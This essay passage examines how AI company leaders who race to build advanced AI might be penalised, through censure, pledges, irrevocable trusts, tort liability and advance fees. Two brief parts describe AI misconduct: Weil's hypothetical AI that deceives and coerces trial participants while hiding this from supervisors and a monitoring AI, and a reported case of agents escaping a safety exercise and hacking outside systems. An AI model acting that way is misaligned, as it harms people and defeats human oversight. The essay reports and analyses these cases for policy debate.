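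Participants' outrage averaged 5.41 when Robert kept the money and 2.45 when he spent it on Johnny. When he had to choose between the boys, it was about 3.8 whichever one he saved. Thinking for a long time reduced outrage from 4.37 to 3.18 when he was choosing between the boys, but raised it from 3.23 to 4.48 when he was choosing between Johnny and the money. Participants thought worse of Robert for hesitating over the money even if he then saved Johnny. They judged him most harshly, and most wanted him punished, when he thought for a long time and then kept the money.

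An AI leader who pleads necessity says he faces a tragic choice between the danger from his own models and a greater danger from a rival's. Many of his critics think he is trading other people's safety for profit. If the public believes him, it will see his long essays about risk as wise and go easy on him. The same essays will count against him if it believes his critics, because he understood the danger, thought about it for years and took the money anyway. Both views can be partly true, since he may fear his rivals and also be getting rich.

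This is awkward for Walzer, who wants a leader penalized even when everyone believes he chose correctly. Robert's slow choice between the boys is the story closest to Walzer's case, and it drew only mild disapproval. A public that fully accepted an AI leader's plea might hardly censure him. He can also influence which description of his choice people accept, and his company can afford to advertise the one he prefers. To that extent he would be setting his own penalty, like the suffering servant.

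The comparison is limited because Robert was fictional and had done nothing to make livers scarce, while the head of an AI company helped create the race he says he is trapped in. People might judge Robert more harshly if he had helped cause the shortage by buying up livers for the previous five years.

The polls in which most Americans favoured regulating and pausing AI can't show which description the public believes, because people can want AI regulated without blaming any particular executive.

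The experiment also suggests that people condemn others partly for their own sake. Participants who had read about the million dollars were more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign than those who had read about the two boys. The researchers call this moral cleansing, an attempt to restore one's sense of being decent. It did no harm here, since more donors would help boys like Johnny. But people who feel cleansed after denouncing an AI company may think they have done enough.

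### A campaign of shame

In 2025 a contributor to an online forum about AI risk called for much harsher censure. He wanted people to stigmatise everyone who leads, works in, funds or defends the effort to build advanced AI, and to call them evil. He argued that ordinary people judge individuals more readily than abstract forces such as competition. He added that if critics say an industry may kill everybody's children and then stay friends with the people who run it, nobody will believe they mean it.

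He also said that the people he condemned could redeem themselves, after intense shame, ostracism and a few months of despair, by exposing what they had seen inside their companies and joining the campaign against the technology. Walzer would have approved of offering them some hope of being clean again. But a leader who still thinks that racing was right can't seek redemption this way without lying.

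One respondent agreed that the work was evil but objected to calling the workers evil, arguing that this ends the conversation and makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually. The first contributor answered that a decade of friendly conversation had achieved nothing, and that it would be better to polarise people while there was still time. Another participant worried about mistakenly driving an innocent person out of society, because that person would be owed much more than an apology. An OpenAI employee who worked on AI safety said that the campaign only made him less willing to talk to the people behind it, and that radicals often set back their own causes.

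Walzer's penalty is for what the ruler did, so public censure would have to condemn an AI leader's actions rather than the leader himself. If the public decides that he is simply evil, it has no reason to honour him for anything, and there is no particular act for which he could complete his punishment.

Outrage also tends to spread to people distantly connected to the offence. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked student activists about buying and selling things such as votes, human organs and the right to adopt orphans. The activists also judged a student politician who had only refused to oppose funding for a group that had invited a speaker in favour of selling adoption rights. Those more outraged by the trades tended to judge the politician more harshly. A campaign against AI leaders could similarly spread to a junior engineer, and then to her husband and a conference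 that let her speak.

Someone who physically attacks an executive is not carrying out this penalty, because he has no authority to punish anyone, nothing limits the harm he does, and his victim has no chance to accept the punishment.

### Who minds being shamed?

Censure hurts only leaders who care what the censurers think, whereas a fine or prison sentence also punishes the shameless. Like personal liability, censure may drive out the most conscientious leaders. But vain people mind disgrace too, and if Hall is right that power encourages vanity, some fairly ruthless leaders would hate to lose their admirers.

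AI leaders may not lose many supporters to public censure, because people disagree about what is shameful. Among the student activists in Tetlock's experiment, selling votes or organs outraged conservatives, liberals and socialists but scarcely annoyed libertarians. The groups were small, with only twelve libertarians, but people who trust markets would plausibly also be slower to condemn a company for racing. When one party denounces an AI leader, the other may embrace him. Support from a White House that speaks of protecting "our geniuses" can offset many hostile editorials.

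The experiment also gives some reason for hope, since liberals and conservatives mostly agreed. Censure that both parties supported would be harder for a leader to dismiss as politics.

### How censure does on the five tests

Having a government quietly withhold honours from a leader is rather different from having the public loudly shame them, and the two approaches have different weaknesses.

| Test | Withheld honours | Public shaming |
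|---|---|---|
| It has a definite size and an end | Fails, because nobody announces how long it will last | Fails, because it may fade in a week or follow him for life |
| Someone else fixes it | Passes, although admirers can honour him anyway | Passes only in part, because others impose it but nobody decides how much |
| It costs him some of what the act won | Passes in part, because he loses glory but keeps his power and wealth | Passes in part, and only if he minds |
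| It names the wrong and the people he wronged | Fails unless somebody explains it | Often names a wrong, but may condemn the man or his whole industry instead of a decision |
| It does not deny that the act may have been right | Passes | Usually fails, because most campaigners think he should have stopped |

A legislature could do better than either by making the kind of statement that Walzer wanted from Churchill. It could name the decision, say whom the decision put in danger, and allow that it may have been the best choice available. It could also bar the leader from public honours for ten years, which would make the penalty specific and limited. Members of both parties would have to vote for the statement and admit their own part in leaving the decision to him.

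Public censure might be enough for a leader who endangered people but harmed nobody. A court would have no damage to make him pay for, and an official body could still tell the people he endangered that he had no right to gamble with their lives. After a disaster, censure would be much too little. Families who had lost someone would not consider denying him medals for ten years a serious response, especially if he still had his shares.

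## Could AI leaders impose the penalty on themselves?

An AI leader who wants to be penalized for racing can give away his own money this week, without waiting for a court or a legislature. He can't easily plead necessity for delaying, because his company can train its models just as fast whether or not he is a billionaire. But a self-imposed penalty is also the easiest to fake. If he chooses the amount, the date and the cause, he is still setting his own punishment, like the suffering servant.

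Camus's assassins also volunteered for their punishment. Walzer calls their execution "not so much punishment as self-punishment and expiation." But the Tsarist authorities set the sentence, so the assassins couldn't choose a milder one. An AI leader could likewise volunteer for a penalty and let others set it.

### Penance and reparation

Basil the Great advised soldiers who had killed to go three years without communion, regardless of how sorry they felt. A bishop set the term, a general would serve as long as a foot soldier, and the congregation could see who was staying away. Basil also scaled the penalty to the killing, and elsewhere in his letters he gave deliberate murderers twenty years and people who had killed by accident ten.

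At least one powerful ruler accepted penance from the Church, though it had no army to force him. In 390 the emperor Theodosius's troops massacred thousands of people in Thessalonica after a riot. Ambrose, the bishop of Milan, refused him communion until he repented, and Theodosius took off his imperial robes and wept in public. The massacre was an atrocity rather than a case of dirty hands, but Theodosius accepted a penalty, as Walzer wants rulers to do.

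In the twelfth century the Byzantine commentator John Zonaras complained that, under Basil's rule, soldiers who fought in one war after another would never take communion. An AI leader whose company releases a new model every few months might similarly never finish his penance, though perhaps that would be right if each release wrongs people again.

Penance also did nothing for the families of the men the soldiers had killed. The "duty to make reparations" that Walzer takes from Robert Nozick is a duty to the victims, and its size depends on what they lost, so the wrongdoer can't choose it. But he can repay a loss without admitting anything, as companies do when they settle lawsuits. To meet Walzer's demand, a leader would have to pay what he owed and say publicly what the payment was for.

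It is hard to calculate reparations for people who were endangered but not hurt. Nozick described a similar difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that if people could break each other's arms as long as they paid afterwards, everyone would live in fear, and nobody would compensate those whose arms were never broken. Most of the people an AI leader puts at risk are in that position.

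### Giving away 80 per cent

The largest sacrifice that any AI leaders have promised is the pledge by all of Anthropic's co-founders to donate 80 per cent of their wealth, which Amodei describes in *The Adolescence of Technology*. His reason is that wealthy people have "an obligation to help solve this problem", meaning the extreme inequality he expects AI to bring. According to Fortune (2026), he fears a concentration of wealth "that will break society." Fortune (2026) also reported that in June his sister Daniela, another co-founder, described philanthropy as part of how the founders think the company should be run.

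These are good reasons to give money away, but the founders would have much the same reasons if they had made their fortunes in an unrelated industry. None of these reasons is that Anthropic has wronged anyone. Charity is penance only if the giver ties it to the wrong, so a driver who runs somebody over and then pays for a concert hall has not begun to make amends.

The founders also chose the percentage themselves, and the pledge does not appear to be legally binding, so for now the public has only their word that they will keep it. Many billionaires have signed a similar promise, the Giving Pledge, to give away at least half their wealth. By one count, only 36 per cent of the original signatories who have since died had done so. Anthropic's founders may well do better.

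Giving away a percentage of one's wealth can also be a smaller sacrifice than it sounds. Fortune cited Forbes' estimate that each founder was worth about $3.7 billion, which predated talks that would have raised Anthropic's valuation above $183 billion. If all of that wealth was in Anthropic shares, each founder owned about 2 per cent of the company. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, by late September, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, a founder who still had 2 per cent would be worth $40 billion. Giving away $32 billion would be extraordinarily generous, but it would still leave him with more than twice as much as he had when he made the pledge.

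The pledge doesn't take away any power either. Amodei has written that people at the front of the AI boom should be willing to give up their power as well as their wealth, but the pledge covers only the wealth. Until a founder hands over his shares, he keeps any votes that come with them, and he may gain influence over the causes he funds.

### The shares Altman didn't take

Altman, unlike Amodei, has no direct stake in his company. He told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, he confirmed an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. Musk's lawyer suggested that Altman had misled the Senate, according to Tech Brew. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that Altman also testified that he had given the original non-profit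 $3.75 million and early employees equity interests worth "a multiple of that".

Altman still has money at stake in OpenAI's success. The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) describes a court exhibit listing his holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, including $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy.

Altman did not forgo shares in OpenAI as a penalty for wrongdoing. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that he now calls the decision a mistake, partly because it made people trust him less. Asked whether he did the job for power instead, Altman said that this "would be closer to true", and added that he wanted interesting, important work and to leave a mark. By his own account, then, the shares he gave up mattered less to him than the rewards he kept.

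In July 2026, Altman's company, OpenAI, was in early talks about giving the US government a 5 per cent stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Altman has argued that this is the best way to share the benefits of AI with the public. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that Basu says OpenAI was seeking in September, the stake would be worth $70 billion, far more than most individuals could pay. But OpenAI's shareholders would bear the cost, and people in other countries would get nothing for the danger they share. The government would also profit if OpenAI won the race, so it would be a poor judge of what the company's leader owes.

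### A promise with no penalty

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the one-page "morally binding" commitment of 29 September 2026, names no penalty for a breach. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, and refers only vaguely to future laws.

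Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. They were taking on a duty for the future, whereas Walzer's protester accepts responsibility for something he has already done, and takes the punishment. Amodei, who also signed, told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Even if the accord had been in force when they did so, it would have given nobody outside the companies the job of deciding what penalty those executives should face.

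Japanese executives have a more concrete custom. After a scandal or a bad year, they often hand back part of their pay for a fixed number of months. In 2017 Nissan admitted that uncertified workers had been carrying out final inspections on new cars in Japan, and it recalled more than a million vehicles. In November its chief executive, Hiroto Saikawa, said that he had been returning an unspecified part of his pay since October and would continue until March.

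Saikawa did better than the signatories of the accord in some ways, since he paid for a particular failure and said when the payments would end. But he chose an amount that nobody else could check, and the money went back to Nissan rather than to the customers driving its cars. An AI leader who copied him would lose even less. One with $10 billion in shares could give up a year's salary and lose less than he might in an ordinary day's trading.

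### A penalty he can't take back

A leader who was serious could put a large block of his shares into an irrevocable trust, which he couldn't later undo. An independent trustee would control the shares and their votes. People outside the company would decide how much he owed for what he had already done, and how much more he would forfeit if he later broke specific safety commitments. The money would go to the people he had endangered, and he would publish a statement of what he had done to them.

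In a made-up example, a leader owns shares worth $10 billion. Last year he released a model before its safeguards were ready, because a more careless rival was about to release something worse. He puts $6 billion of his shares into the trust. The outsiders set a permanent penalty of $2 billion for last year's release. The trustee holds the other $4 billion for ten years. Each time the outsiders find that he has broken one of the listed commitments, he forfeits $1 billion, and he gets back whatever is left at the end. He finishes with $8 billion if he keeps every commitment and $4 billion if he breaks four.

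The trustee should sell the shares as soon as the law and the company's rules allow, and keep the money in low-risk investments such as government bonds. Otherwise the people the leader endangered would get more money if his company raced faster.

The $2 billion would do more good if the trustee spent it on protecting the people the leader had put at risk, for example by stockpiling vaccines against engineered diseases or securing hospital computers. Dividing it among them would be pointless, since each person would get about 25 cents if that means the whole world. The leader shouldn't choose the projects, because that would make the payment ordinary philanthropy. Any forfeits should go first to people the broken commitment actually hurt.

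The statement would cost him no money, but his lawyers would probably fight it hardest. In it, he should name the release, say which safeguards were missing and how large he thought the danger was, and admit that the people exposed to it had never agreed to it. He could add that he would do the same again in the same position. Anthropic's prospectus comes close to part of this with its warning, quoted by Basu, of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." But a prospectus is for investors, who can choose whether to take the risk and hope to profit from it. An executive who misleads them about revenue can be personally liable, as Tsetis points out, so they get careful warnings, while most of the other people at risk get nothing comparable.

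The outsiders also need authority over him, which he can give them by agreeing in advance to obey judges appointed by someone else. Businesses do this when they sign contracts that send disputes to arbitration, and courts will usually enforce the arbitrator's decision even against a party that regrets signing. A leader could let national science academies nominate the panel, or have its members drawn by lot, like a jury. The panel would be able to take his money, but it would speak for the public only if the public accepted it.

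This design suits Amodei better than Altman, who has almost no OpenAI shares to put into a trust. Altman could use his stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, but he would keep all his power at OpenAI unless he also gave up some of his authority.

On the five tests, such a trust does much better than the pledge by Anthropic's founders.

| Test | The founders' 80 per cent pledge | An irrevocable trust |
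|---|---|---|
| It has a definite size and an end | Passes in part, because the percentage is fixed but a founder could take the rest of his life | Passes, because the panel sets the sums and the trust has an end date |
| Someone else fixes it | Fails, because the founders chose the percentage themselves | Passes if others choose the panel, although he decides how much to put within its reach |
| It costs him some of what the act won | Passes in part, because he gives up wealth but keeps his position | Passes, because he loses money and votes |
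| It names the wrong and the people he wronged | Fails, because the founders present it as an answer to inequality | Passes if he publishes an honest statement |
| It does not deny that the act may have been right | Passes, because giving to charity says nothing against racing | Passes, because the statement can defend the decision |

### Can he buy absolution?

A rich man who settles his guilt with a payment will remind some people of indulgences. The medieval Church let believers reduce the punishment still due for their sins through prayer and good works, which came to include giving money. In 1517 Martin Luther attacked preachers who talked as if a coin in the box could free a soul. The Church's official teaching was stricter. Believers still had to repent and confess, and an indulgence reduced only the punishment that remained after God had forgiven the sin. An AI leader should likewise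 have to publish his statement before any payment counts as a penalty rather than a donation.

Fines also hurt the rich less, so Finland scales them to income. In 2002 Anssi Vanjoki, a Nokia director, was fined €116,000 for riding his motorcycle at 75 kilometres an hour where the limit was 50. The leader's panel could likewise scale the penalty to his fortune, but someone who has paid $8 billion out of $10 billion can still buy nearly anything he wants. Losing the votes may therefore hurt him more than losing the money.

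He would also miss the time he lost. Basil's soldiers had to wait three years whether they were rich or poor. The panel could therefore add a fixed term away from the industry, which would last as long for a billionaire as for anyone else.

Even then, no one would have to forgive him. The panel can decide when he has paid what he owes, but the people he endangered can accept the protection he paid for and still think he had no right to risk their lives.

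## Would a known penalty separate real necessity from pretended necessity?

A leader who puts billions of dollars of his own shares beyond his reach and still races gives people some reason to believe that he thinks racing is necessary. Without a penalty, leaders can plead necessity and lose nothing. Walzer wanted the moral stakes to be high so that rulers would not override moral rules "too quickly or too often." If every AI leader knew the penalty for racing beforehand, perhaps only those who believed racing was necessary would still do it.

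Levy thinks that anyone who defends the penalty as a deterrent has abandoned the idea of dirty hands. But here the penalty is meant to deter leaders who falsely claim necessity, and they are ordinary wrongdoers. A leader whose necessity is real should still race and accept the penalty.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that a leader races if

g + aB > qP

Here g is what he expects to gain personally, in money, power and glory. B is the benefit he believes the public will get if he races instead of stopping, which is negative if he thinks racing does more harm than good. He multiplies B by a, the weight he gives to other people's good compared with his own. P is the size of the penalty and q is the chance he will ever suffer it, so qP is the expected penalty.

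Suppose a leader gains g = 10 from racing, gives the public's interest a weight of a = 0.5, and faces a penalty of P = 60 with probability q = 0.25. The expected penalty is then 15. A sincere leader believes racing is worth 40 to the public. He counts half of that, adds his own gain of 10 and gets 30, which is more than 15, so he races. A pretender makes the same case in public but privately believes racing will harm the public by 10. He subtracts half of that from his own gain and gets 5, so he would race if there were no penalty but doesn't when the expected penalty is 15.

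The penalty stops the pretender but not the sincere leader, without anyone having to know their motives. This works only because the expected penalty, 15, is above the 5 needed to stop the pretender and below the 30 that would stop the sincere leader. With a one-in-four chance of payment, any penalty between 20 and 120 would work, while one above 120 would stop both. If the chance of payment, q, falls to 0.05, the expected penalty is only 3 and the pretender races again. Stopping him would then take a penalty of more than 100.

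A penalty might also make racing less necessary for the sincere leader, if his reckless rivals are pretenders and the penalty stops them. If B then fell from 40 to 5, racing would be worth only 12.5 to him, and he would stop too. This works only for rivals the penalty can reach.

### Honest mistakes and selfless leaders

Three more leaders show where the penalty fails. All five give the public's benefit a weight of 0.5.

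| Leader | Personal gain | Public benefit he believes in | What racing is worth to him | If the expected penalty is 15 | If it is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 10 | 40 | 30 | Races | Races |
| Pretender | 10 | −10 | 5 | Stops | Races |
| Overconfident (the truth is −100) | 10 | 40 | 30 | Races | Races |
| Selfless | 0 | 20 | 10 | Stops | Races |
| Self-interested | 10 | 20 | 20 | Races | Races |

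The overconfident leader believes that racing will bring the public a benefit of 40, but it will do harm of 100. His calculation is the same as the sincere leader's, so any penalty big enough to stop him would stop the sincere leader too. If he had known the truth, racing would have been worth −40 to him and he would have stopped without any penalty. The penalty therefore tests whether a leader believes racing is necessary, not whether he is right. This is a serious weakness, because many of the mistaken rulers Walzer worried about are sincere.

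A penalty could still give him a reason to check. Suppose the penalty is 60 for a leader who lets independent experts examine his case for racing, and 150 for one who refuses. Refusing would carry an expected penalty of 37.5, more than racing is worth to him, so he would have to let the experts in. He might not believe their findings, but the public would at least hear them. The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that legislatures consider a similar rule, under which a company's officers and directors would be personally liable if it wrongfully caused a catastrophe and had not employed credible independent investigators.

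The last two leaders both believe that racing would bring the public a benefit of 20. The penalty stops the selfless one, who gains nothing himself, but not the self-interested one. If they are right about the benefit, the penalty has removed the better man from the race. If the selfless leader gave the public's good its full weight, racing would be worth 20 to him and he would carry on too. But if the benefit were 12, the penalty would again stop only the selfless leader, because racing would be worth 12 to him and 16 to the self-interested one.

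Taking away the personal gain would work better. If every leader had to give up his gain before he raced, racing would be worth −5 to the pretender, and he would not race, even without a further penalty. The two leaders who believe in a benefit of 20 would both race. This is a better reason than any in Walzer's text for requiring a leader to give up some of what he gained by the act. But money is the only part of the gain that he can easily hand over in advance. Altman took no shares in OpenAI and says he wanted to leave a mark, a gain he can't give up beforehand.

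The model also assumes that a penalty doesn't affect a leader's conscience. In "A Fine Is a Price" (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Haifa that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents came late, and they continued to do so after the centres dropped the fine. They seem to have felt that they were paying for a service rather than imposing on the teachers. An AI leader who accepted the penalty for creating a danger might likewise feel entitled to create it. This is a good reason for the penalty to include censure.

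### Why he might never pay

The penalty works in the model only if the leader thinks he may really face it. In an AI race, he has several reasons to doubt that.

A leader who wins the race may escape punishment. If his company controls the most capable AI in the world, the government that ought to punish him may depend on that AI for its economy and defence, and may also fear him. Even a government that could still punish him might not want to, since his success would have made him popular. A leader who expects to win can therefore assume that he would be punished only if he lost.

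He may also cause a catastrophe so large that nobody can punish him. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, notes that the damages would bankrupt the company or the legal system might no longer work. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if he can't pay what a court orders, and Cristian Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, describes a catastrophe this large as an extreme case. Governments often pay when private insurers can't, but Trout notes that they couldn't pay after an existential catastrophe either.

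Ramakrishnan gives an example of how this distorts decisions. A developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1 per cent risk of causing $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule would do better, because a developer that took more care would have some chance of escaping liability. But he expects any kind of liability to partly fail when the harm is this large.

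Liability could even make a company race faster. If a company has caused one disaster and expects a ruinous judgment, another disaster can cost it little more. It may then take larger risks, hoping to earn enough to survive, which Ramakrishnan calls gambling "for resurrection."

Racing is also hard to punish because it goes on for years. Walzer's ruler gives one order, and the bombs are due to explode within a day, so an inquiry could begin the following week. An AI leader can always say that the next model is the critical one and that punishing him now would help his rivals. He may be right each time, in which case his punishment would be postponed indefinitely.

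Suppose a leader thinks he has a 70 per cent chance of winning and becoming too powerful to punish, a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that leaves no working courts, and a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident small enough for a court to deal with. If half of those accidents end in a penalty, his chance of being punished is only 5 per cent, the figure at which the pretender races again. Raising the stated penalty would not help much if he thought his chance of receiving it was nearer zero.

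### Damages for a near miss

One remedy is to charge developers for catastrophes that nearly happened. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The victims' lawsuit could then make the developer pay for the larger danger before a catastrophe bankrupted it or left no court to hear the case.

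Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that using such a system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

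Weil would make a developer pay for endangering people it never hurt, although somebody must still get hurt before a court can act. This answers a complaint about the rule in the case of the ship at the dock, where the owner paid only for the damage he did. The incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face might be a suitable test. The damage was small compared with what such agents might do, and a court could ask how likely something worse had been.

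The proposal also deals with the overconfident leader better than a fixed penalty does. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil explains that the jury should use the risk that a reasonable person would have estimated with the information the defendant had, or should have had, at the time. A leader who sincerely thought his system was safe would still pay a great deal if no reasonable person would have agreed with him.

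Weil admits that the legal obstacles are large. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to let them greatly exceed ordinary compensation, whereas in his example punitive damages are 200 times as large. He thinks state courts could relax the requirement of malice or recklessness, or legislators could write a new rule, though the bills of 2026 rely mostly on other kinds of liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, argues for strict liability because it would encourage developers to make models safe before releasing them, but it would encourage only developers who expect to be able to pay.

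Trout agrees that the due process objections are serious and adds practical ones. Small accidents that reliably indicate a larger danger may be hard to find. Courts would have to guess at the connection case by case, and their guesses would vary a lot. A developer facing such unpredictable awards might decide that spending on good lawyers is less risky than spending on safety research. Weil answers the general worry about guesswork by arguing that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of the danger. A jury makes its estimate after a particular system has failed, so it knows more than a regulator who decides beforehand.

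Weil's figure of $2 billion also depends on every such use of the system leading to a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten did, a jury would have to award $20 billion for the same effect, and many companies could not pay that either.

The most worrying objection is that there may be no near misses. An AI system capable of causing a catastrophe might behave perfectly until it caused one. Developers could also learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil conceded this danger and said the damages should depend heavily on how closely the small harm was connected to the large one. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he also accepted that courts can't realistically hold a company liable for helping its rivals catch up and making the race more reckless. An AI leader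 could therefore make the race more reckless in this way, which is one of the worst things he is likely to do, without ever owing these damages.

Ramakrishnan's objection applies to liability of every kind. A company that investigates its own products may produce evidence that a plaintiff later uses against it, so the threat of lawsuits discourages it from investigating. He finds this especially disturbing in AI, where the companies know the most about the danger. He concludes that governments need to require safety investigations and let independent people check them before anyone gets hurt.

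### Paying before anything happens

Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee before each large training run, based on how dangerous experts think the run is. The government would ask both independent experts and the developers how likely various disasters are, and how they expect other people to answer. It would reward answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. If most people answer honestly, each person does best on average by answering honestly too. A developer would still want to understate the danger to lower its own fee, so the government could leave out that developer's answers when calculating the fee.

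In the model, paying in advance makes q equal to 1. A certain payment of 15 then has the same effect as a one-in-four chance of losing 60. Paying in advance also suits Walzer's idea of a determinate penalty, because the leader knows what he owes and can finish paying it. If the experts think a project is much more dangerous than its leader does, they can set a fee high enough to stop him even though he is sincere.

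Weil thinks such a charge would be hard to set because the danger a particular decision adds is harder to measure than a ton of carbon dioxide. He would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for potentially more dangerous models. A developer could not release a model if no insurer would sell it an affordable policy and its investors would not put up enough money to replace one. This requirement would also make the developer pay early and give a more cautious party a say in the decision.

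But neither the fee nor the insurance premium is a punishment. The company pays both, so the leader may lose very little, and nobody tells him that he has wronged anyone. Like the parents in Haifa, he might reasonably conclude that he has bought permission. Making him forfeit some of his own shares in advance, with a public statement of what he did, avoids both problems and doesn't require him to be around for punishment later.

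### Should it matter how the race turns out?

A leader who pays the penalty in advance might fairly ask for his money back if the race ends well and his rivals turn out to have been reckless.

He can find some encouragement in Merleau-Ponty's view of political guilt. *Humanism and Terror* (1947) is about the Moscow trials of the late 1930s, in which Stalin's government condemned old revolutionaries such as Nikolai Bukharin. In the preface, Merleau-Ponty says that a politician can't defend himself by his good intentions, because other people suffer the results. In his view, failure is a fault, and only success can finally make reasonable what began as daring and faith. Anyone who takes a political role for the chance of glory, he adds, also accepts the risk of infamy, and may deserve neither.

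Walzer calls this "a kind of delayed utilitarianism", since it justifies an act by its actual results instead of its predicted ones. That is a little unfair to Merleau-Ponty, who denied that success makes everything right. He wrote that the Soviet victory at Stalingrad could not justify the trials, because nobody could have foreseen in 1937 that they would contribute to it, and it was never certain that they had been necessary. On this view, Hitler would have been just as contemptible if he had won, because a good policy must succeed but success doesn't prove that a policy was good. So winning the race would not be enough to show that an AI leader was justified.

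Merleau-Ponty also discusses Frenchmen who collaborated with Germany in 1940 because they thought its victory was inevitable. He holds them responsible even if they were disinterested, because a fact is never an excuse and people help make it irrevocable by assenting to it. This argument should trouble an AI leader who says that somebody will build the technology anyway.

Walzer's better objection is that the anxiety of a gambler "is of no great moral interest" and does little to prevent terrible crimes. A penalty that depended on the outcome would least deter the people who most need restraint. Suppose the penalty is 60 and applies only if the race goes badly. A leader who puts the chance of that at 40 per cent expects to lose 24 and may well stop, while an overconfident rival who puts it at 2 per cent expects to lose only 1.2 and will carry on.

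It is also unclear when anyone could declare the race a success. A 1970 review of Merleau-Ponty's book in The New York Review of Books compared political acts to buying shares, which may look like a mistake after six months and a good decision after a year. Historians still disagree about Caesar's conquests. An AI leader might look like a benefactor in 2035, after his systems have cured several diseases, and like a criminal in 2045.

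Results deserve some attention for two reasons. A disaster can reveal how dangerous a decision was, as Weil says, though people must then avoid blaming the leader for what nobody could have known. The people hurt also need compensation, which nobody can calculate until the harm happens.

But these are reasons to investigate accidents and compensate victims, not to let a lucky leader off. Suppose two leaders release equally dangerous models on the same day, for the same reasons and with the same safeguards missing. One model shuts down a hospital's computers and three patients die, while the other causes no harm. Both leaders should receive the same penalty, because they made the same decision and took the same chance with other people's lives. Many people would want to punish the first more severely, just as courts punish a drunk driver more severely if he kills someone, but the penalty should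 depend on how much danger each leader imposed and what each knew or should have known about it. The first also owes reparations to the patients' families. If the race ends well, the public can honour both leaders for it, but it shouldn't reverse their penalties.
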